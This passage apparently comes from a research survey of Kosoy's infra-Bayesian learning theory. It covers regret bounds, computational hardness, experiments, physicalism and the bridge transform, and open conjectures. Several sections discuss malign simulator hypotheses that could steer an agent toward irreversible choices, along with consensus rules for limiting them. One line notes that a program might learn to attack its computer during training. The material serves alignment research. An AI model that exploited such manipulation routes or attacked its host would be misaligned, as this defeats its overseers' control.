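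Her algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and selects the one with the highest worst-case value. It then plays the arm that is best under that hypothesis until the average outcome narrows the set substantially, and selects again. If the selected hypothesis's worst-case value was too high, the outcomes contradict the hypothesis and the algorithm discards it.

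After N rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most of the order

R · S^(−1) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C.

The average regret per round therefore falls roughly as 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. Kosoy also proved lower bounds showing that some of the other quantities are unavoidable.

| Symbol | Meaning | Must a general bound depend on it? |
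|---|---|---|
| D_Z | Dimension of the space of hypotheses | Yes, at least in proportion |
| D_W | Number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome | Unknown |
| R | Size of the largest hypothesis, in a norm based on its predictions | Yes, at least as R^(1/3) |
| S | How steeply the credal sets meet the edge of the space of outcomes | Yes, at least about as S^(−1/2) |
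| C | Difference between the highest and lowest reward | Not settled by her lower bounds |

S is small when a credal set only grazes the edge of the space of outcomes, like a line that barely enters a ball. A slight error in the line's position then greatly changes which part of it lies inside the ball. In one family of such problems with D-dimensional arms, regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)) if the sets come closer to grazing the edge as N increases. For D = 11, this lower bound is N^0.8, which is much worse than √N.

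The same family suggests that hypotheses in the form of inequalities can be hard to learn. Kosoy's bound covers only equations, such as "the average number of trips is 0.4". In the limit of her example, these become inequalities, and no bound with an exponent independent of D can hold. This is awkward for a theory meant to provide safety guarantees, because "harm occurs at most 1 percent of the time" is an inequality. When there are only a few arms, as with the two slot machines, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits can handle inequalities.

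The more general theorem also gives a weaker bound in familiar cases. In an ordinary linear bandit, the average reward is a linear function of D features of the arm. Kosoy's theorem gives a regret of order D²√N, although Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade had already achieved D√N, which is the best possible up to logarithms. With 20 features, the general bound is 20 times weaker, and it takes 400 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. These figures compare proven bounds, and the algorithm might perform better than its bound.

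Learning is much faster if errors are easy to notice. Suppose that whenever a hypothesis predicts too high a reward and leads the agent to choose a poor arm, its predictions for that arm differ from the truth by at least a fixed margin. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of N. Malign hypotheses are at the opposite extreme, because their predictions match the truth exactly until the simulators choose to depart from it.

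### A prediction market for incomplete hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy removed the extra factor of D in 2025. Their general theory gives a bound proportional to D_Z instead of D_Z², which matches the classical result for linear bandits. It also covers reinforcement learning in episodes, where each action is a policy for a whole episode and each outcome is everything that happens in it.

The theory adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues devised for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose a learner has an estimate of how the world responds to its actions, but cannot yet rule out other hypotheses that predict nearly the same observations. The coefficient measures how much reward the learner could be missing if one of them is true. When the coefficient is small, the learner can choose actions that either earn high reward or provide useful information.

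For credal sets, the comparison between an estimate and a hypothesis has to be one-sided. A hypothesis that allows payout rates from 0.3 to 0.7 can produce the same results as one that allows only 0.5, but not the reverse. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure how far the estimate lies outside the hypothesis's credal set, and an estimate inside the set counts as a perfect match.

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes a reliable profit if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds lie outside its credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis cannot win more than all the wealth, so the odds can't stray far from its credal set for long. For a finite class H, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared error over all rounds is at most

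ln(2|H|/δ).

With 2^500 hypotheses and a 1 percent chance of failure, this is about 352. Like Solomonoff's guarantee, it limits the total error without limiting when the errors occur.

Appel and Kosoy also add a bettor that always bets the reward will be lower than the market predicts. Without it, the learner could keep overestimating rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis states that an arm yields a reward of at least 0.7, and the arm actually yields 0.8, but the market keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor cannot profit from correcting it. The added bettor profits from any persistent overestimate, and so prevents it.

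The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret do not match. For one rate at which the coefficient can shrink, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order T^(1/2), ignoring the contribution from estimation. Still, when good estimates are possible, the bounds determine which classes of hypotheses a learner can learn with regret that grows as T raised to some power below 1.

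For reinforcement learning with H steps per episode, n states, k actions and T episodes, the new bound is H√(n³kT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), but depended less strongly on the number of states. With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, and with rewards scaled the same way in both bounds, the new bound becomes smaller than the old one only after about 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

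The guarantee also assumes that every episode begins in the same state and that the true hypothesis holds in all of them. A mistake can ruin one episode but not the next, so the bound does not cover the kind of irreversible choice that simulators would try to bring about.

### When learning becomes intractable

Regret bounds are stated in terms of rounds of experience and don't include the computing time the learner needs between rounds. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, by Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, addresses this for bandits with credal sets. They call a learner efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds T and the size of the problem's description, and its regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power less than 1.

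Kosoy and Pathak found such a learner for one class of problems. The set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, and the reward is linear. Every hypothesis consists of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome, and no credal set may be too close to tangent to the surface of the outcome ball. They first obtained regret of order T^(2/3). GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then used their notes to improve this to √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

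The true hypothesis confines each arm and its average outcome to an unknown flat subspace. The learner represents what it knows about this subspace by an ellipsoid, and then proceeds as follows:

1. For each arm, it finds the lowest value of the reward plus a penalty, where the penalty grows as an outcome moves away from what the ellipsoid covers. It picks the arm for which this value is highest.
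2. It plays the arm repeatedly and keeps a running average of the outcomes.
3. When the accumulated penalty for this average reaches a threshold, it enlarges the ellipsoid to take in the new direction and picks an arm again.

The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T, and each stretch of play adds roughly √T to the regret. The first step is the hard one to compute because it requires maximizing a minimum. When both sets are balls, Kosoy and Pathak convert it into a single maximization with six quadratic constraints, which a known algorithm solves efficiently.

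Small changes to this class make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient learner would also solve many problems that have no known efficient method, such as finding the best way to cut a network in two.

| Arms | Outcomes | Effect of the arm on the equations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Shifts them | Efficient, regret of order √T |
| Simplex | Ball | Shifts them | Efficient, regret of order √T |
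| Ball | Simplex | Shifts them | NP-hard |
| General polytope | Ball | Shifts them | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Also multiplies the outcome | NP-hard |

Finding the best arm is easy when the arms form a simplex (a triangle generalized to any number of dimensions), because the learner needs to consider only the corners, and there are few of them. But a cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners. Kosoy and Pathak let each corner stand for a way of dividing the n points of a network into two groups, and choose the hypothesis so that the arm's worst-case value rises with the number of links between the groups. Finding the best arm therefore requires finding the division with the most links between the groups, called the maximum cut.

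In these hard cases, an agent that already knows the true hypothesis still can't efficiently find the best arm. This makes learning hard too, because the agent could use an efficient learner to plan. It would simulate the learner playing against the known hypothesis, return nearly the worst outcome each round, and pick at random one of the arms the learner chose. If the learner's regret is low, this arm is probably close to the best.

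Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. In another of their examples, every hypothesis and every arm is a group of k points in a network, and the best arm is the group that the hypothesis names, so a planner only has to copy it. But if the network contains groups whose points are all linked to each other, the adversary can return the same picture of the network in every round, one consistent with all of those groups. A learner with low regret would then have to find such a group, which is an NP-hard problem.

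The hard case with a simplex of outcomes is the most worrying in practice, because a digital agent can distinguish only finitely many observations, and probabilities over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. However, these results concern the hardest problems in each class, and an agent may face easier ones. The usual alternative for learners whose hypotheses are all false is agnostic learning, which guarantees performance close to that of the best strategy in a given class. It has similar difficulties, and is often intractable even in supervised learning, where the learner only has to label examples correctly.

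### What caution cost in experiments

Aryal and colleagues first checked that the infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when it has no Knightian uncertainty. In four games with two slot machines, the two agents made the same choices and had the same losses. Any difference in the later tests therefore comes from how the agents represent uncertainty.

They also ran the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the transparent box and 10 dollars or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the closed box earns 10a dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10a. The agent took one box when a was above 0.55, where the two averages are equal, and both when it was below, which is optimal. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test showed that it could choose well but not that it could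 learn.

Caution lowered the infra-Bayesian agent's performance in the test with a hidden risk of losing 1,000 points. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret was about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior and 1.6 for a second Bayesian that had the same prior but used Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian's regret was also higher at the 95th percentile, at 40.0 compared with 4.8 and 6.8 for the two Bayesians, so bad luck does not explain the difference. But the infra-Bayesian suffered no catastrophes, while each Bayesian suffered one in 1.5 percent of runs.

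Whether this was a good bargain depends on how common risky worlds are. The published figures correspond to runs of about 100 rounds. Avoiding the better machine costs 0.4 points per round in a safe world, or 40 points per run. Using it in a risky world costs an average of 9.6 points per round, or 960 per run. If p is the share of risky worlds, always avoiding the better machine costs less on average than always using it when

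40 × (1 − p) < 960 × p,

which means when p is above 4 percent. At 1 percent, the cautious player loses about 40 points per run to avoid an average loss of less than 10. Someone who knows that p is this low has no reason to be so cautious. Someone who cannot put a number on p may still accept the cost, especially if a mistake could be far worse than 960 points.

Random exploration did little to help a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. In mostly risky worlds, Thompson sampling lowered its median regret only from about 610 to 595. The hidden risk was so unlikely to occur on any single play that the agents suffered most of their losses before they had learned about it.

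These games involve only a few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also note that their regret bounds remain linear, so losses could still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Why the first physicalist agent must welcome computation

Physicalism restricts which values an agent can have, because the bridge transform limits how likely a program is to be idle but not how likely it is to run.

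If we replace each set α in any contribution in Br(Θ) with a smaller set α′ that still contains the actual computational universe y, the new contribution is also in Br(Θ). The first condition still holds because y is in α′. In the second condition, the smaller set only makes χ delete more cases, which leaves a smaller version of a contribution already in Θ, and Θ contains all smaller versions of its members. With the smaller sets, the physical state fixes more outputs, so more programs count as running. Whatever the agent believes, it must therefore allow for the possibility that more programs are running, up to and including all of them.

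This possibility is harmless if the agent wants programs to run, because the worst case is then the one in which as few as possible do. That was so in the example of the simulated garden. Now suppose that the program q simulates a torture chamber instead, and that the loss is 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. In the worst case, q runs whichever button the agent presses:

L_pol(left) = L_pol(right) = 1.

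The agent has no reason to prefer either button, even if one is far more likely to start the torture. Adding a third button that certainly does nothing would not help, since its worst case would also be 1.

Kosoy and Appel therefore restricted the agent's values with the monotonicity principle. It requires that

L(y, α′) ≤ L(y, α) whenever y ∈ α′ ⊆ α,

so running more computations can never increase the loss.

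### Red rooms and green rooms

Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that cares only about its own experiences. It can find itself in a red room or in a green room, has no memory, and never moves between them. Let R be its program deciding what to do in a red room, and G its program deciding what to do in a green one. If entanglements between the two programs are left aside, the universe runs neither, only R, only G, or both. The principle requires

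L(neither) ≥ L(R) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(G) ≥ L(both).

The agent may still prefer green rooms to red ones, or the reverse. But it cannot prefer running neither program, in which case it never exists, to any other outcome, and it cannot prefer having one of the experiences to having both.

Suppose a red room means agony and a green room pleasure. Many people would then rather not exist than exist only in the red room. The table's second column gives invented losses for someone with this preference. The third shows what happens if a designer gives these losses to the agent anyway. Because the transform always allows more programs to run, the agent judges each case by the worst loss among that case and all cases that include it.

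| Programs that run | Losses for the person | Losses that guide the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 1 |
| Only R (agony) | 1 | 1 |
| Only G (pleasure) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The values in the third column satisfy the monotonicity principle, although those in the second do not. The agent now treats non-existence as being as bad as agony, and it gives up nothing to prevent a red room from being added to a green one. The worst-case rule therefore changes the values to satisfy the principle even if the designer ignores it.

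Death ranks last for the same reason. Kosoy and Appel's construction for a selfish agent with a longer life assigns each history that the universe realizes the loss of the worst life that could follow from it. The agent's loss is the lowest of these losses over all its realized histories. If the agent dies at 40, its later experiences are never realized, so its death counts as badly as the worst possible life that begins with those 40 years. Any actual continuation is at least as good. Because the construction takes the lowest loss, a single copy with a good life also outweighs any number of copies in torment.

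Kosoy also concludes that destroying the whole universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating another world with no causal connection to this one can never make things worse on balance, however much its inhabitants suffer. The loss also depends on what programs output, but she does not think this changes the overall picture.

These consequences conflict with what many people want, since people can easily imagine fates worse than death. When a reader asked how the theory could describe human beings, Kosoy said she did not know. A year after publishing the theory, she called this conflict the strongest objection to it and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". A commenter suggested that the preference for death over extreme suffering might be a side effect of our ancestors' powerful evolved drive to avoid certain kinds of harm,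 and so might not survive full reflection. Even if the preference did arise this way, that doesn't show people would be wrong to keep it.

The restriction to monotonic values is especially serious for Superimitation, in which an AI infers its user's values and pursues them. An AI with monotonic values cannot represent a user's preference for death over endless torture. It might prolong a life the user would want to end, or create suffering minds without treating this as a loss.

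Monotonic values have one advantage against simulators. An agent with these values regards no computation as worse than non-existence, so simulators cannot gain extra leverage by threatening to run computations full of suffering. The worst they can threaten is that the computations it values will not run. An agent that can regard some computations as worse than non-existence is open to more kinds of threat, although its losses may still be bounded.

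### The conservative bridge transform

Marcus Ogren's 2025 *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a revised theory based on Kosoy's mathematics. The theory replaces the original operation with the conservative bridge transform and allows agents to disvalue computations.

The constraint arises because the original transform always leaves open the possibility that extra programs are running, and the worst-case rule then counts those programs against every policy. The change introduces a conservative rule that treats a program as running only to the extent that the hypothesis makes the physical state depend on its output. The agent can then believe that an unwanted program is not running.

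In the torture example, a rule of this kind would let the agent tell the two buttons apart. With the two hypotheses from the garden example, the losses become

L_pol(left) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6

L_pol(right) = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

The agent presses the right button. If there were also a button that did nothing under either hypothesis, pressing it would have a loss of 0, so the agent would press it instead.

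The revised theory gives up a property of the original transform. Under the original, refining a description of the physical world, or replacing it with a more detailed one, can narrow the agent's beliefs about which programs run but never contradict them. In the example of the red or green lamp, the colours alone gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 that the program runs, and taking the lamp's temperature into account narrowed this range to exactly 1.

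A conservative rule would keep only the lower end of the range and set the probability at 0.5. The more detailed description still gives 1, so the two descriptions contradict each other even though both are correct about the lamp. If the program simulates someone in pain, the expected loss doubles from 0.5 to 1 when the agent takes temperature into account. An agent with the coarser description might accept a plan that it would reject if it knew more physics. The original transform avoids this error because it never excludes extra computation, but for the same reason its agents cannot disvalue any computation.

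## What has been proved and what is conjecture

Kosoy and Appel have proved a good deal about worst-case learning and the bridge transform, but not that either protects an agent from simulators. The argument for this protection depends on seven claims, and only the first three have full proofs, each limited in scope.

| Claim | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A learner can do well even if none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly | Proved for bandits and for episodes that restart from the same state | Worlds with traps |
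| The bridge transform gives consistent answers about which programs run | Proved for finite sets | Infinite sets of programs and physical states |
| Physicalist and Cartesian agents value policies alike if a real boundary separates the agent from the world | Proved for causal environments | Environments that simulate the agent in situations that never arise |
| Malign hypotheses are not vastly more probable than the true one | Informal argument | A simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses |
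| A physicalist agent learns to act well | Expected, not proved | A regret bound and a settled definition of counterfactuals |
| Two physicalist agents in the same universe come to agree | Informal conjecture | A definition of belief, then a proof |
| A consensus rule stops simulators from steering the agent | Bound on the number of questions for a simple Cartesian predictor | A version for physicalist agents |

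### The bridge transform on finite sets

Kosoy and Appel's theorems about the bridge transform assume finitely many programs and finitely many physical states. Under these assumptions, every hypothesis has a bridge transform, and small changes in the hypothesis cause only small changes in its transform.

Other theorems show that the result does not depend on arbitrary choices in how a hypothesis is written. Suppose a hypothesis covers one program that adds two numbers and another that doubles the sum. The second output follows from the first, so it makes no difference whether the hypothesis includes the second program from the start or the agent fills in its output afterwards. The agent also learns nothing new by replacing each physical state with a list of what it fixes about programs and applying the transform again. A third theorem supports the agent's practice of transforming each hypothesis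 separately before averaging, by showing that merging the hypotheses first gives the same answer if they have no physical states in common.

These properties are the main argument for the definition. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that they were not led to it by the intuition behind it, which is that outputs may vary freely as long as the facts fixed by physics stay the same. Gergely Szűcs, who wrote *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, finds it unprincipled that the definition tests a computational universe against every function from Γ to Γ. A computational universe is a list of outputs of separate programs, and some of these functions scramble the whole list.

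Continuity can fail when there are infinitely many physical states. Suppose a pointer on a dial stands at 0 if a program outputs 0, and at 1/n if it outputs 1. For every n, the pointer's position depends on the output, so the program certainly runs. In the limit, the pointer stands at 0 either way, and the program may not run. Kosoy and Appel expect a weaker kind of continuity to still hold.

An agent with no fixed lifespan has infinitely many possible histories h and therefore infinitely many programs G(h), which raises a separate difficulty. Kosoy has proposed a structure for this case that divides a computational universe into finite pieces, each of which can depend on only finitely many others.

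This is probably the least serious gap for the argument about simulators, because a finite set can be large enough to describe any finite universe over a limited time. But a prior over all computable universes needs infinite sets, and so do theorems about what an agent learns in the long run.

### When the physicalist agrees with the Cartesian

A theory that removes the boundary between agent and world should still produce sensible results when one exists. Kosoy and Appel call this an important sanity test and prove that physicalism passes it for a large class of environments.

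A Cartesian environment can be rewritten as a physicalist hypothesis. The programs are the agent's code run on every possible history, so a computational universe is a policy. The physical states are complete records of what the agent saw and did. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about its policy, and the Cartesian environment determines which records are likely under each policy.

For example, suppose a lamp shows red or green with equal probability, and the agent then presses a left or a right button. There are four policies. If the record shows a red lamp and the left button, it fixes the agent's response to red but leaves its response to green open. The universe has therefore run the agent's code on red and need not have run it on green. Let the loss be 0.1 for pressing left on red and 0.3 for pressing right on green. A Cartesian agent values the policy that does both at

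0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

The physicalist agent gets the same number. The bridge transform also allows the universe to run the agent's code on both colours, but Kosoy and Appel's loss for a selfish agent counts only the history in which the agent does best. An extra history therefore cannot raise the loss, so the worst case does not include one.

Corollary 4.3 of their theory states that this equality holds for every policy under three conditions. The environment must be causal, meaning that what happens next depends only on what the agent has actually done, or it must be a credal set of such environments. The agent must care only about its own history, and the environment's predictions must be consistent with what the agent's computer can output.

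In this first result, the computer can run only the agent's own code. Corollary 4.5 extends the equality to a computer that also runs other programs. These programs must not be entangled with the agent, so the agent's beliefs about their outputs must be the same whichever policy it follows. The bridge transform may not determine which of the other programs run. Kosoy and Appel show that the answer lies between two extremes, one where the physical state fixes all the other programs' outputs and one where it fixes none. A selfish agent's loss is the same at both extremes, so this uncertainty does not affect it.

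The assumption about entanglement excludes a computer that simulates the agent. A physicalist, unlike a Cartesian, would expect to experience such a simulation, so the two should value it differently.

The equality also fails for some environments that depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Suppose Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega decides how to treat the agent by simulating the whole life the agent would have had after heads. A Cartesian agent counts only its life after tails. A selfish physicalist also counts the simulated life, which determines the loss if it is the better of the two. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact that an agent with less selfish goals should be able to avoid, but they have not proved that it can.

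These theorems show that physicalism does not spoil ordinary decisions. They do not cover the defence against simulators, because their assumptions exclude anything that runs the agent's code and studies what it does, as simulators do.

### Quantum mechanics as a test

If a physicalist hypothesis can use whatever terms suit the physics, the theory should handle quantum mechanics. In Szűcs's toy model, the agent and its environment evolve together by the usual quantum laws, and the wave function doesn't collapse when the agent observes something. A physical state lists an outcome for every possible measurement of the whole system, and quantum theory's standard Born rule gives the probabilities of the outcomes for each measurement.

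Szűcs compares the result with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which every observation collapses the system to a single outcome. Exact agreement fails in three ways:

- The highest probability that the universe never runs the agent on a given history can differ from the Copenhagen probability that the history does not occur.
- The universe may run the agent on several incompatible histories, so the theory behaves like a many-worlds interpretation.
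- The same policy can have different expected losses under the two interpretations.

Weaker results do hold. The probability that no copy of the agent makes any observation in a given set can be close to 1 if the set is very unlikely by the Born rule, but must be close to 0 if the set is very likely. Szűcs studies the absence of copies because the highest probability that some copy makes a given observation is always 1, since the bridge transform never rules out extra computation.

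The losses under the two interpretations can remain different even over a long lifetime, because a single early step may determine everything that follows. Szűcs proves a weaker long-run relation between the two losses if the agent can always reach any state from any other. This condition excludes traps, so the result does not cover the irreversible decisions that simulators would target.

Szűcs's model is evidence that physicalism can accommodate a theory unlike classical physics without giving any one kind of measurement a special status. The model assumes the Born rule. It provides little evidence about bridge rules, because Szűcs writes the agent's tape and policy directly into the physical laws, whereas an agent in the real universe would have to find its code in physics whose laws do not explicitly include it.

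### No agreed way to measure simplicity

The argument that simulators lose their advantage compares the lengths of two descriptions. For a Cartesian agent, the programming language of the Solomonoff prior defines these lengths, even if nobody can calculate them. Physicalist hypotheses have no agreed equivalent of this prior, and Kosoy and Appel listed a natural one among the things still to define when they published the theory. The figures of 300 bits for the true hypothesis and 360 for the malign one are invented, and without such a prior they have no precise meaning yet.

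Kosoy has sketched one candidate, in which each hypothesis is a program that can query two oracles about the outputs of other programs. The first oracle answers according to the actual computational universe y, and the second according to an alternative, y′. The program also receives random bits, and ambiguous bits that represent Knightian uncertainty. It must decide whether the physical state rules out y′, and it may decide that it does only if the oracles gave different answers to one of its queries. Physics can therefore fix an output only if the program that describes physics has used that output or something that depends on it. A standard completion then makes the hypothesis satisfy the theory's other requirements.

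To support the argument about simulators, such a prior would need two theorems. The first would show that changing the language changes description lengths by at most a constant, as it does for ordinary programs. The second would show that picking out an agent's observations no longer adds to the length of the true hypothesis. Without the second theorem, a badly chosen language could bring back something like a bridge rule, much as a vocabulary of values would.

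Even a well-defined prior might be useless in practice. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks for a "frugal universal prior" and a physicalist version of it. A frugal universal prior would favour simple hypotheses and be rich enough to describe the real world, while still letting a computer learn and plan in a reasonable time. The known priors that allow fast planning cover only worlds with few states or a special structure, exclude traps, and usually do not favour simplicity. Once traps are possible, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

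### Predicting with a tractable measure

Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, takes a step towards a frugal prior. The paper deals with predicting the next symbol of a sequence, and replaces the length of the shortest program with measures of simplicity that a computer can use efficiently. One measure is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a set of rules that builds a string by joining shorter strings. The Fibonacci word, for example, starts with the strings 0 and 01, and each later string joins the previous two:

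010, 01001, 01001010, and so on.

About 30 rules of this kind produce more than a million symbols.

Her algorithm splits the sequence so far into factors. Each factor is either a symbol that has not appeared before or the longest block that also occurs earlier. To predict the next symbol, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It finds every earlier place where the current, unfinished factor occurs.
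2. Each of these places votes for the symbol that followed it there.
3. The algorithm predicts the symbol with the most votes.
4. When the true symbol arrives, only the places that voted for it keep their vote. If none did, a new factor begins.

Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake within a factor, at least half of the voters are wrong and lose their vote. It can therefore make at most log₂ n such mistakes per factor, where n is the length of the sequence, plus one on the factor's first symbol. With m factors, the total is at most

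m(1 + log₂ n).

The factors of the Fibonacci word have lengths 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, so its first million symbols contain 29 factors. The bound allows about 600 mistakes in a million predictions. The algorithm also stores the sequence in compressed form, which keeps it fast on highly repetitive data.

Kosoy also measures simplicity by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can compute any symbol in the sequence from the digits of its position, read from left to right. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses automata that read the digits from right to left, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examines a tradeoff between efficiency and the range of sequences that a measure can describe. Both papers still concern predicting a single sequence.

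These results replace an uncomputable ideal with algorithms that run, but they are far from a physicalist prior. The predictor takes no actions and has no hypotheses about physics or about which programs the universe runs. The guarantee in the first paper also weakens when part of the sequence is random. In Kosoy's example with even and odd bits, random odd bits would make the number of factors so large that the bound would allow mistakes on roughly half of all symbols. It would then no longer guarantee that the predictor learns the rule for the even bits.

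A straight-line program can only join blocks, so a short one cannot run a universe in which simulators evolve. This makes the measure safe from Christiano's argument, but only because it cannot express the laws of physics compactly. A prior that could express them compactly might also admit the simulators' universe, and its designers would again have to compare the two lengths.

### No guarantee that the agent learns

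Kosoy and Appel expected physicalist hypotheses to allow faster learning because these hypotheses do not include bridge rules, but they said when they published the theory that they had not yet proved this. Their formula defines the best policy under a given prior, but it does not show that a physicalist agent will do nearly as well as one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. The bounds for bandits and episodes do not show this either, because they apply to learners whose actions and observations are fixed in advance.

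A regret bound would also test the definition of fair counterfactuals, which excludes copies with false memories. Under a simpler definition that counts every copy, simulators could start a copy halfway through its life, which would take much less computation than running it from the beginning.

When Kosoy and Appel proposed the fair definition, the only result supporting it was that its conditions on a policy ignore histories in which the agent remembers an action the policy would never have taken. Szűcs's theorems hold under both the fair definition and the simpler one, so they do not help to choose between them. It would be more useful to prove that agents can learn under the fair definition in cases where they cannot under the simpler one.

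Kosoy later proposed a precise definition of learning for physicalist agents. It divides the agent into three parts:

- The Simulator runs whatever programs it receives.
- The Learner chooses which programs to run and, at the end of training, writes a program for dealing with the world.
- The Controller runs that program and handles the agent's actual observations and actions.

The Learner succeeds if its average loss exceeds that of the best available policy by an amount that shrinks to zero as computing time grows. It may need to choose its experiments at random, because otherwise Murphy could make programs behave differently in exactly the cases that the Learner tests.

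Under this definition, the agent learns mathematics rather than physics. Kosoy's reason is that traps make it impossible in general to learn which physical hypothesis is true, but an agent with enough computing power can learn what programs output. The agent can then come close to the best policy under its prior about the physical universe.

A theorem of this kind would make the agent more competent without making a bad prior safe. If the prior favoured a malign simulation, better knowledge of mathematics would help the agent work out what the simulators wanted. The definition also leaves out side effects of the programs run in training. Kosoy thinks a program is unlikely to learn how to attack the computer during training, when the algorithm receives no outside observations, but she does not prove that it can't.

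Kosoy notes that, even with the conservative bridge transform, an agent cannot learn with confidence that a program is not running. She expects this to limit the guarantees that anyone can prove.

### From agreement to a limit on simulators

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy labels the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture informal. The theory has no update rule, so someone must define what it means for two agents to reach similar beliefs before the conjecture can be proved or refuted.

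One approach would be to give both agents the same loss function and prove a bound on how much worse one agent's preferred policy looks to the other. The bound would depend on how much evidence the agents share and how many bits separate their priors. To be useful against simulators, it would have to hold before the simulation departs from reality, when evidence cannot yet correct the difference between the priors. A smaller first step would be to prove that physicalist agents agree about which programs the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel leave this question open too.

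Agreement would not by itself limit the simulators' influence, since two agents can agree on a malign hypothesis. For that, the theory needs a bound on ε/δ, the ratio between the total prior weight of malign hypotheses and the weight of the true one:

total weight of malign hypotheses ≤ K × weight of the true hypothesis.

If K were a million, a consensus rule might need about a million questions, which would take 12 days at one per second.

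Such a theorem needs a definition of a malign hypothesis. Kosoy has a tentative measure of how far a program behaves like an agent with a goal, which might help identify simulators. But the measure relies on the Solomonoff prior, so it has many of AIXI's problems. Her conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour essentially determines its utility function is false as she first stated it.

The proof would also have to work even though nobody knows the length of the true hypothesis. It might do so by turning any malign hypothesis into an honest one that is only slightly longer. Wyeth's limit on what simulators gain from the bridge rule has roughly this form, though he argued for it informally and in the Cartesian setting.

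Even with a good value of K, the consensus rule would need to be adapted. The version with a known bound removes a hypothesis whenever it predicts a person's next answer wrongly. A physicalist agent chooses a whole policy in advance and keeps all its hypotheses, so it needs another way to decide which ones still count and whether they agree. It could, for example, act only when all sufficiently probable hypotheses under which it has its present history imply the same action. That rule would need its own proof that the agent rarely has to ask a person.

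A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems, though she had found no new faults in it. She has since renamed the theory formal computational realism, to match the vocabulary of academic philosophy. The revised bridge transform does not close these gaps. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for Kosoy's research group, lists the group's main areas of work as compositional learning, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions between several agents. The first could help to supply a frugal prior, and the second includes work on traps. The list does not include proving the agreement conjecture or a limit on simulators.
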